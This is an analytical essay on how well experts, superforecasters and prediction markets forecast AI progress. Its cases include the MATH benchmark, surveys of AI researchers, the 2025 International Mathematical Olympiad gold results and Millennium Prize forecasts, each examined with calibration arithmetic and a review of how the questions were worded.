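Steinhardt gives two points on the AI experts' curve for MATH in 2024, a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Take a straight line between them. A score of 90% is two thirds of the way along, so

$$F(90) = 0.50 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.45 = 0.80,$$

and the experts' probability of 90% or more comes out at 20%.

Metaculus resolved its question on MATH for the same date at 94.8%, and on this line the probability of 94.8% or more is about 6%, well below the institute's 21.4%. Two things could explain the gap. The tournament may have resolved its question at a lower score, since the rules on tools and training data can change a MATH score by ten points or more. Or the institute may have averaged the experts' individual probabilities instead of taking one from the group's median curve. If five experts give an outcome 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 60%, the median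 is 5% but the average is nearly 20%. If the 21.4% is an average, it could come from a few people who expected very fast progress, and the typical expert may have given the outcome a much lower probability.

For a question about a date, the curve *F* runs over years, and its value at July 2025 is the probability of a gold medal by then. The superforecasters' 2.3% is below the 5th percentile, the lowest that the tournament collected. A person whose 5th percentile was 2027 gave 2025 less than a 5% chance, but whether that means 4% or 1% depends on how the analyst extends the curve below the 5th percentile. The olympiad figures are good evidence that both groups thought gold by 2025 very unlikely, but weaker evidence that their estimates differed by a factor of exactly 3.7.

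### How much four related questions can show

If a group's forecasts were unbiased, probabilities like those in the table would average about 50% in the long run. The actual averages, 24.6% and 9.7%, are much lower, but some of the shortfall comes from how the four questions were chosen, and some could be bad luck.

The olympiad question could be scored in 2025 only because it resolved early. If no AI had won gold by then, the question would have stayed open, and the superforecasters would not yet have received credit for their 97.7% confidence that it wouldn't happen so soon. Any early review of "when will it happen?" questions identifies forecasts that were too slow but misses those that were too fast. The other three questions had a fixed date, so they are a fairer basis for judging the direction of error.

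On those three, the experts' probabilities add up to 0.90 and the superforecasters' to 0.37. If the results were independent and a group's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the chance of a total of *s* or lower (for *s* up to 1) would be

$$\frac{s^3}{6},$$

which is 12% for the experts and 0.8% for the superforecasters.

But the results were not independent, because all three scores came from large language models and rose with the same advances. If the results had been perfectly correlated, the three questions would count as one, and the chances would be about 30% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters. The actual chances lie somewhere between these figures and those for independent results. The experts' low benchmark forecasts could therefore be ordinary bad luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the superforecasters' forecasts, though a single surprise, that language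 models improved much faster than they expected, would be enough to explain all three misses.

Dependence among the questions also weakens the comparison between the groups. The four ratios in the table multiply to 65, which would be overwhelming evidence for the experts' view if the questions were independent. If they were all effectively one test, the evidence would be a factor of two to four, which would still favor the experts and agrees with Steinhardt's 2023 ranking. He had no 2024 results at the time, so he used the Metaculus forecast as a stand-in. Metaculus then gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would beat the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would beat the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%.

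He thought the AI experts were overconfident too. His median for MATH was almost the same as theirs, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, two and a half points higher than theirs. He attributed the difference to his practice at calibration.

The four questions can't show that AI experts in general forecast AI well, because the participating experts were volunteers from a particular community and few of them answered any given question.

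### The other questions

Across all 38 questions scored in September 2025, many of them not about AI, the experts' advantage disappeared. The difference between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of participants, and was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this "overall performance parity".

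The experts' lead on AI didn't carry over to climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide straight from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. One pattern that could fit both the climate and AI results is that specialists expected more change in their own field than generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate where change was fast and less accurate where it was slow. This is a guess based on two climate questions and a handful of AI ones. If so, experts might have done worse than superforecasters in a tournament about fusion power or self-driving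 cars.

The superforecasters and experts scored far better than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put it around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

However, individual forecasters did not beat either of the two simple baselines, "no change" and "continue the trend". The institute attributes this to the many questions for which "no change" was an excellent forecast, because they concerned either unlikely events that didn't happen, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, or quantities that change slowly.

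A forecast that the MATH record would stay at its 2022 level of 50.3% would have missed Metaculus's figure for the end of 2024 by more than 44 points. The AI experts' median missed it by 15. Extrapolating the trend would have come closer than either. The record rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in the ten months before July 2022, and continuing that pace on the log-odds scale for another thirty months gives a forecast above 99.9%, which is five points too high. However, that trend deserves little weight because it is based on only two points, one of which was Minerva.

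Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend. Taking the median could help much less on the AI questions, because nearly all the errors were in the same direction.

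### Accuracy now and beliefs about 2100

The tournament's main purpose was to learn about long-run risk, and the two groups' forecasts of it were far apart. In 2022 the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI. The experts gave a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%.

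The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would help people choose between these risk estimates. If the participants who did best on the 2024 questions had also been the most or least worried, that would have been a reason to move towards their view. The institute sorted the participants into four equal groups by accuracy, compared the groups' median risk estimates and found no consistent pattern. The correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was significant.

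How strong is that finding? The tournament was too small to pick up a weak link. With between about 110 and 169 people (depending on how one treats the dropouts), a correlation has to reach 0.15 to 0.19 before it stands out from chance. The accuracy scores are noisy as well, since luck matters over 38 questions, and noise pulls an observed correlation towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}},$$

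where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If that share were 40%, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.19, about the smallest value the tournament could detect. A strong relationship is unlikely, and a modest one is still possible.

Short-run results can help show which side is right about AI risk only if the two sides made different short-run forecasts, and they mostly hadn't. When the researchers compared the people most and least concerned about AI risk, they found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. The two groups disagreed about how to reason about the danger itself. Some reasoned from the specific ways such systems might behave, and others from how rarely predictions of disaster have come true. A score on MATH can't show which approach is better.

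The more worried group came closer to the truth on all four AI questions, which gives the experts' view some support. The overall accuracy score obscures this because it also covers topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. When the superforecasters were asked to suppose that transformative or general AI had arrived by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, from 0.38% to above 1.5%. So if they had been persuaded that their expectations of AI progress were far too slow, they would have moved a good part of the way towards the experts' 3%, but might well have stopped short of it.

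Skill at predicting other people's forecasts did correlate with beliefs about risk in 2023. The participants who were best at it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute was testing this skill as an early sign of who would prove reliable in the long run. So far, real outcomes have not shown the less worried participants to be more accurate. The skill is also doubtful evidence about the risks themselves, because people with ordinary opinions can more easily guess everyone else's.

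The long-run forecasts may also be less precise than they look, because small probabilities are hard to tell apart, even for people with years of practice. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in a million") gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought that superforecasters and experts would be much less sensitive to the format, though nobody had tested this. In the tournament's closing survey, 78 superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second probability cannot be lower than the first, because the period before 2100 includes the period before 2070.

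### What 2030 may add

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to see whether the people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight, and whether those who are accurate over eight years have different views on existential risk. Several of the questions concern AI's effects on the economy, which the 2024 benchmarks barely touched. They cover the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, US spending on computing research, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. If AI capabilities continued to exceed the forecasts while these measures barely changed, the superforecasters' caution would look much better than it does on the MATH benchmark.

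The tournament also asked for forecasts of MATH scores in 2030. Little more can be learned from that question because the benchmark is close to saturation, where scores are too near the maximum to distinguish systems.

The most quoted of the 2030 questions is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five experts answered. If Bostrom affirms it, that would be real evidence in the experts' favour, since they thought it nine times as likely, but if he doesn't, the result would hardly distinguish the groups, which gave that outcome 99% and 91%. Either way, the result will depend on one person's judgement of what counts as artificial general intelligence.

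A forecasting question is more informative when the two sides give very different answers and the result would change their minds about the larger dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute later worked with 22 people who disagreed about AI to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would shift their beliefs the most. The worried participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers of the 2022 tournament had to write their questions before anyone had mapped the disagreement in that much detail.

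## The surveys of AI researchers

Only 32 of the tournament's experts worked on AI, and they had volunteered for months of debate about existential risk. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed a much larger and more typical group of machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Among other things, she asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a history essay or winning the World Series of Poker. Two assessments of the answers appeared in 2023. One praised the 2016 respondents' accuracy, and the other concluded that experts had not anticipated language models.

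### Who answered

In the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The 2022 survey got 738 responses from authors at the same two conferences, a response rate of 17%. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran a survey in October 2023 that widened the pool to six leading conferences and journals and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, 15% of the people they reached. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the December 2024 survey, *ESPAI 2024*, had more than 1,000 respondents.

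With response rates this low, the results could be misleading if people with strong views replied more often. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, as a precaution, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it. The 2016 respondents had shorter careers and fewer citations than a sample of people who hadn't replied, but neither trait predicted when someone expected human-level AI.

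Where respondents had studied made a much bigger difference. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, while those with degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia still expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

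### Asking for a year or for a probability

Each respondent saw only a few milestones, four of the 39 in 2023. That produced about 250 answers per milestone, but in 2016 some milestones had as few as 24. Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

Half the respondents named the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its probability at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Either way, the researchers had three points for each person. They fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that person *i* gave to the milestone within *t* years, and averaged the curves of all *n* people:

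$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The expected date is when the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting and averaging the curves involve judgement calls.

The two forms of the question give different curves, though in principle they should give the same one. In 2023, respondents who named years put an even chance of human-level AI 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. An effect even half as large on a milestone expected in seven years would move its date by several years, which is about the size of the errors that the later assessments tried to measure.

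Other changes of wording had larger effects. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2047. A different group answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other occupations, and then estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They gave this an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years after the first.

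### Expected and actual dates

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander graded the 32 milestones that appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The table compares his dates with those that Grace and colleagues reported for 2016. It covers eight milestones that he counted as met and five that were overdue by his dates.

| Milestone | 2016 survey, reported by Grace and colleagues | 2016 survey, Alexander | 2022 survey, Alexander | Reached, according to Alexander |
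|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Learn to sort long lists of numbers | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write simple Python code, such as quicksort | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2023 | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| The same for open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
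| Give good answers where no definite answer exists | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | 2020 | 2025 | Not by June 2023 |
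| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2023 | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Match human telephone-banking staff | 2024 | 2022 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |

The 2022 respondents did especially badly on the Python milestone. They expected AI to reach it in 2025 (other accounts of the survey give a date around 2027), but by Alexander's grading AI had already reached it in 2021. They also expected AI to win at poker in 2027, though a program called Pluribus had beaten professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019.

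The two columns for 2016 differ by up to three years, although they describe the same survey. Alexander says only that he used the median prediction. Fifteen of his 32 dates are exactly 2026, so they look like the median answers of respondents who named a year, many of whom must have said "ten years". Grace and colleagues combined the answers to both forms of the question and got dates from 2024 to 2031 for those fifteen milestones.

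### "Just right" or surprised

Alexander concluded that the 2016 respondents had got AI progress "just right". By his count, they had put six milestones too early and six too late, and only the Angry Birds result fell outside the range they had thought likely. He singled out the history essay, which AI managed in 2023, the year they had expected.

Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, and the journalist Kelsey Piper argued on Planned Obsolescence that progress in language models had surprised experts. They accepted that the 2016 survey respondents were reasonably well calibrated overall, but wrote that the errors followed a pattern, with games and robotics advancing more slowly than expected and language and programming faster.

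The table supports them on this. By Alexander's own dates, AI wrote Python code five years earlier than forecast, and it answered open-ended questions, answered questions with no definite answer, and explained its moves in games four years earlier. The overdue milestones are mostly games and a household chore. The errors cancel out when averaged over all the milestones, as they did in the Metaculus tournament, but the survey was still a poor guide in 2016 to whether chatbots or laundry robots would come first.

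The history essay is weaker evidence than it looks. By the dates that Grace and colleagues published, the respondents expected AI to reach that milestone in 2026, three years later than it did. Of the eight milestones in the table that AI had reached, none came later than those dates, and five came about three or four years earlier. Alexander's favourable verdict therefore depends partly on which summary of the answers he used.

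The result also depends on when a milestone counts as met. In scoring the 2016 survey, he recorded that AI could turn a short video into a 3D scene in 2021 and transcribe accented speech in noise in 2022, which put both among the six milestones that arrived earlier than forecast. His table for the 2022 survey lists both as unmet. If he had treated them as unmet throughout, only four of the 2016 forecasts would have been too late, compared with the five to eight he scored as too early, depending on whether a miss of a year or less counts. The respondents would then have looked somewhat too optimistic about AI instead of balanced.

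The survey's definition of "feasible" also makes the forecasts harder to grade. A task is feasible if a well-funded lab could do it within a year, so AI could have met a milestone before anyone demonstrated it. Labs had little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so the fact that no AI had beaten the best players by 2023 does not strictly prove the respondents wrong. For the language milestones, the same definition makes the forecasts look worse, because a lab that released a capable chatbot in late 2022 could presumably have built one by the end of 2021.

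Some milestones also have strict conditions. The Go milestone, for example, requires a program to beat the best players after playing only as many games as they have, roughly 50,000. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was already famous when the survey went out, had probably played a hundred million games.

### The 2022 answers

No one disputed the second survey. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI reached earlier than expected and none that it reached on time or late. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

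He considered whether the survey had confused people. Grace had kept the 2016 list unchanged, so it included things AI had already done, and respondents might reasonably have assumed that those questions meant something harder. That could explain the poker answer. But OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones that AI had not yet met when people answered. Respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

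The tally of nine forecasts too late and none too early still overstates the evidence. AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey, and five came with a single product, so the tally mostly counts one surprise several times. No forecast could have proved too early by June 2023, because the earliest date the respondents gave for any milestone was 2024.

A better test is whether the respondents ordered the milestones correctly, since the order does not depend on how fast AI advances overall. They expected Angry Birds to be the first task AI managed. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they expected soonest and the ones AI managed.

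### How the dates moved

Alexander explains the contrast between the two surveys by arguing that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of forecasting a date. He cites Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away. A researcher with no firm view might say five or ten years for a task of medium difficulty, and give the same answer whenever someone asks.

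If respondents had a particular date in mind, the expected date should have stayed the same between the 2016 and 2022 surveys unless they learned something new. If they always answered "about seven years", it should have moved six years later. The median shift was three years later, halfway between the two.

Language models improved enormously between 2016 and 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Yet the date by which researchers expected AI to give good answers to questions with no definite answer moved later, from 2026 to 2032. ChatGPT could do this in November 2022. Luck is therefore a plausible explanation for some of the accurate 2016 forecasts. Researchers may have habitually answered five to ten years, and several of these tasks happened to be that far away.

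Some of the movement could be noise. Only 45 people took both surveys, and a median based on a few dozen answers can shift by years when different people reply. The largest shifts also went the other way, toward earlier dates. The forecast moved 29 years earlier for proving publishable mathematical theorems, 24 for top performance in the Putnam mathematics competition, and 14 for writing a bestselling novel. Respondents in 2016 had expected all three to be decades away, so those forecasts had more room to move.

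After ChatGPT and GPT-4, expectations shifted quickly. Between 2022 and 2023 the respondents moved 21 of the 32 milestones earlier and 11 later, and the average date came forward by a year. The forecasts of human-level AI moved much further:

| Even chance, unless stated | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| The same, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
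| Machines better at every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date by which AI could do every task barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, in about fourteen months. This cut the remaining wait by more than a third. The wider pool of respondents doesn't seem to explain the shift, since Grace and colleagues found that people from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest. More likely, few researchers had strong reasons for choosing 2060, and a year of impressive products was enough to change their minds.

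Although other forecasts moved earlier, the one for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, moved later. Respondents in 2023 expected this in about 2050, and by Todd's account those in December 2024 expected it in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

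## Mathematics: olympiad gold and famous open problems

Forecasts about AI and mathematics have centred on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best school students, and on the solution of a famous open problem. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve such a problem around 2054. AI systems reached gold level at the IMO in July 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize Problem fourteen months later. Nearly all forecasts for the open problem were far too late. The olympiad forecasts were more mixed, and some questions stayed unresolved even after two companies had announced gold-level scores.

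### What would count as a gold medal

Contestants at the olympiad attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. A complete solution earns seven points, so the maximum is 42, and about 8% of contestants win gold. The score needed for gold changes from year to year, and was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

An AI can't enter the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) as an ordinary contestant, so anyone writing a forecasting question about it had to decide how an AI could take part. The strictest rules came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal meant to remove any ambiguity about scoring. The AI would receive the problems and write its answers in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It would have as much time as a student, with no limit on computing power and no partial credit. Its developers would have to release it as open source before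 the first day of the contest.

The proposal never got beyond a draft. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called it "basically an inactive idea from many years ago" in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024). Daniel Selsam, who had been driving it, had come to believe that ordinary language was the better approach. Forecasting questions still relied on it. Kalshi's real-money market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* named the Grand Challenge committee and the trading firm XTX Markets as judges of the outcome.

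XTX Markets had launched the AIMO Prize in November 2023, offering $5 million for the first publicly shared model to reach gold standard in a competition the organisers approve. Unlike the Grand Challenge, it requires the AI to read the problems in the same form as students do and write solutions that a panel of experts can grade. Both contests require public release, which ruled out any company that kept its best system private.

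Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) also requires the system to be open source. The score must come from the most recent olympiad, so a developer can't claim gold on problems whose solutions have been online for years.

The best-known forecast had looser rules. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, had been arguing about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden, and in November 2021 they looked for a prediction they disagreed on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

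They bet credibility instead of money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, and otherwise Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1, \qquad \log_2\frac{1-0.08}{1-0.16} \approx 0.13.$$

One bit means that an observer who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A reader objected that this claim was far too strong for a question neither man had spent much time on. Christiano agreed and moved it into a footnote.

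He wrote detailed rules only in 2025, in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept a company's grading of its own system if the result looked defensible. The AI could draft many proofs as long as it chose one itself, but a company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the one that won gold. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest.

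| Question | Language | Time limit | Public release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | Lean only | 4.5 hours a session | Open source before the contest | Lean's proof checker |
| AIMO Prize | Ordinary language | Set by the approved competition | Required | Panel of experts |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet | Either | 4.5 hours a session | Not required | Either man, by conceding |
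| Manifold, 2025 contest only | Either | 4.5 hours a session | Not required, but result due within a month | The market, from reliable reports |

### How the odds moved

The longest series of forecasts gives a median date for the first gold medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the median for each July, apparently from Metaculus. The October 2024 row is a Metaculus median for the first gold by an open-source system, and the percentages are Manifold prices.

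| Date | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Date of first gold | 2043 |
| Early 2022 | Gold by 2025, Christiano's bet | 58%, then 40% |
| July 2022 | Date of first gold | 2029 |
| July 2023 | Date of first gold | 2028 |
| July 2024 | Date of first gold | 2026 |
| September 2024 | Gold at the 2025 contest, Manifold | 65% |
| October 2024 | Date of first open-source gold, Metaculus | July 2026 |
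| January 2025 | Gold at the 2025 contest, Manifold | 77% |
| After April 2025 | Gold at the 2025 contest, Manifold | 52% |
| Shortly before the 2025 contest | Gold by 2025, the bet | 45% |
| 19 July 2025 | Gold by 2025, the bet | 93% |

Between July 2021 and July 2022, the median forecast date moved fourteen years earlier. During that year OpenAI announced a system that proved some olympiad problems, and Google's Minerva broke the record on the MATH benchmark. A few months later, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters still put the probability of gold by 2025 at 2.3% and domain experts put it at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' figure was almost the same as Christiano's.

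Manifold's traders were much more optimistic than either group, but they lost confidence in the last months before the contest. One reason was that the leading language models scored under 5% in a test on the US olympiad, whose problems call for complete proofs. Traders argued that companies had trained the models on problems with short answers, where a model can reach the right number by guessing. Others replied that Gemini 2.5, released soon after the test, had scored about 25%.

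One trader noticed that real-money markets were at 30% when Manifold was at 70%. Another suggested that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. If so, the gap came largely from the wording of the questions.

A few people had been confident for years that AI would win gold. In 2023, Mikhail Samin bet that gold by 2027 was more than 70% likely. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* used the Metaculus criteria but dropped the open-source condition, so that a private system would also count.

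### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 came within one point of gold, solving four of the six problems for 28 points, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Two former medallists, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, scored the proofs by the olympiad's rules. Even one more point would not have won the bet for Yudkowsky, because people had first translated the problems into formal language by hand and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

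AlphaProof did solve the sixth problem, which only five of the 609 contestants had solved. This would not have counted for Christiano's 4% forecast either, because he had committed in advance to a rule for choosing the hardest problem. The rule usually chose the sixth, but it chose the third if the third was combinatorics and the sixth algebra, as in 2024. Google DeepMind's systems did not solve the third problem or the other combinatorics problem.

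On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It worked in ordinary language, without tools or the internet, within the students' time limits. Three former medallists graded each proof independently, and OpenAI finalised the scores once they agreed. The model scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold.

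Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of Gemini that also worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. The IMO's own coordinators graded its proofs by the criteria they used for students. They reviewed only the answers and did not validate the system or the process behind it, so the conditions of the test are known only from the company's account. Google DeepMind said it had given the model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general tips on olympiad questions.

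OpenAI's result has no official grade because the company had not joined the IMO's arrangements for AI companies. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the IMO had invited the company to a Lean version of the contest about two months earlier, and that it declined because it was working in ordinary language. The cooperating companies had agreed to hold back their results for a time after the contest. OpenAI published after the closing ceremony, as a board member had asked, but critics thought it should have waited longer out of respect for the students.

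The mathematician Terence Tao said he would not comment on results whose testing method had not been disclosed in advance. He noted that a team leader could improve students' results without writing any of their proofs by giving them days instead of hours, letting them work together, submitting only the best of six attempts, or withdrawing silently if none was good enough. An AI company can do the equivalent of all of these. Christiano's rules allowed some of them, such as running many attempts in parallel and choosing one automatically, and banned others. Tao's objection applies most strongly to comparisons between companies, or between AI and students, and less to the forecasts, whose terms mostly set no limit on computing power.

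The contest was also a poor test of whether AI had improved. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. The third problem is usually one of the two hardest, but more than 15% of contestants solved it, the highest share in ten years. If it had been harder, the forecasters who said No might have looked right for another year.

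In 2021 Wei's doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, asked him to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark by July 2025. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### One result, several verdicts

Christiano conceded, and the Manifold market on the bet resolved Yes. OpenAI announced its result four days after his cut-off date of 15 July, within the week for which he had promised to give companies the benefit of the doubt about late changes to their systems. Both companies had five complete solutions, so his ban on partial credit made no difference. His rules were clear enough only because he had written them in such detail. A parallel sweepstakes version of the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* closed without an outcome because its criteria were not good enough.

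Christiano had forecast that AI would probably not solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved the sixth. He had expected that if AI won gold, it would be with a conventional theorem prover in a lucky year. He thought such a program could solve geometry, some inequalities and the easiest problems, which would be enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years. That fits the near miss of 2024 quite well. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model would solve the hard combinatorics problems.

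He had once been an IMO contestant, and he blamed part of his error on a tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. But before the 2025 contest, he said that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records Yudkowsky's side of the bet as a hit, which overstates his success. He gave gold a 16% chance, so he too thought it unlikely. His Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

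The results did not satisfy the questions that required an open-source system. Neither company had released its system, so the Metaculus question stayed open, and its later estimate was 15 August 2026, about a month after the next olympiad. The results were even further from meeting the Grand Challenge's conditions, since both systems had worked in ordinary language rather than a formal one.

The sharpest mismatch was on Polymarket, another real-money site. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces the question, whose opening sentence stated that the market would resolve Yes if any AI got a gold medal at the olympiad by the end of 2025. The question then listed the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the sources for settling it. Despite the two results in July, a Yes share cost a tenth of a cent in the last trades. A trader who read only the opening sentence could have forecast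 the event correctly and lost the whole stake. About 930 people had traded some $1 million of shares.

Forecasting questions about publicly available systems led to an argument over prompts. The creator of the Manifold market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* relied on an independent evaluation in which no public model came close to gold. Huang and Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* then reported gold-level results from three leading public models, using carefully designed prompts and having each model check and repair its own proofs. Two of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, were publicly available before the contest.

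The creator doubted that anyone could have found such a prompting strategy without knowing the solutions. He offered to refund Yes traders double their winnings if the same strategy also got those models gold or near-gold at the 2026 olympiad. This is a sensible test, because a prompt tuned to one set of problems should fail on the next. The case also shows how hard it is to date a capability, since the models were available in time but the method that got them to gold came later.

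### Did the medal say anything about research?

Christiano wrote in 2022 that losing the bet would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. That would double the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. Transformative AI means systems that change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Mathematicians were more doubtful about what the medal implied for their own work. Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he could not help any of the researchers there. He called it an open question whether AI would progress from school techniques to problems that need a deep understanding of modern ideas. Daniel Litt, another research mathematician, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while a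 good research paper takes months or years. Litt still thought AI would probably overcome many or all of the obstacles during his career.

OpenAI's researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the same timescales. Wei pointed out that AI had moved from problems that take skilled people a few seconds to ones that take them one minute, then ten, and now a hundred. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said she would not be surprised if models were contributing to original mathematics within a year. Her forecast was better, though she gave no probability that could be scored.

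### Forecasts of a famous problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are the usual standard for a famous open problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. By 2025 people had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

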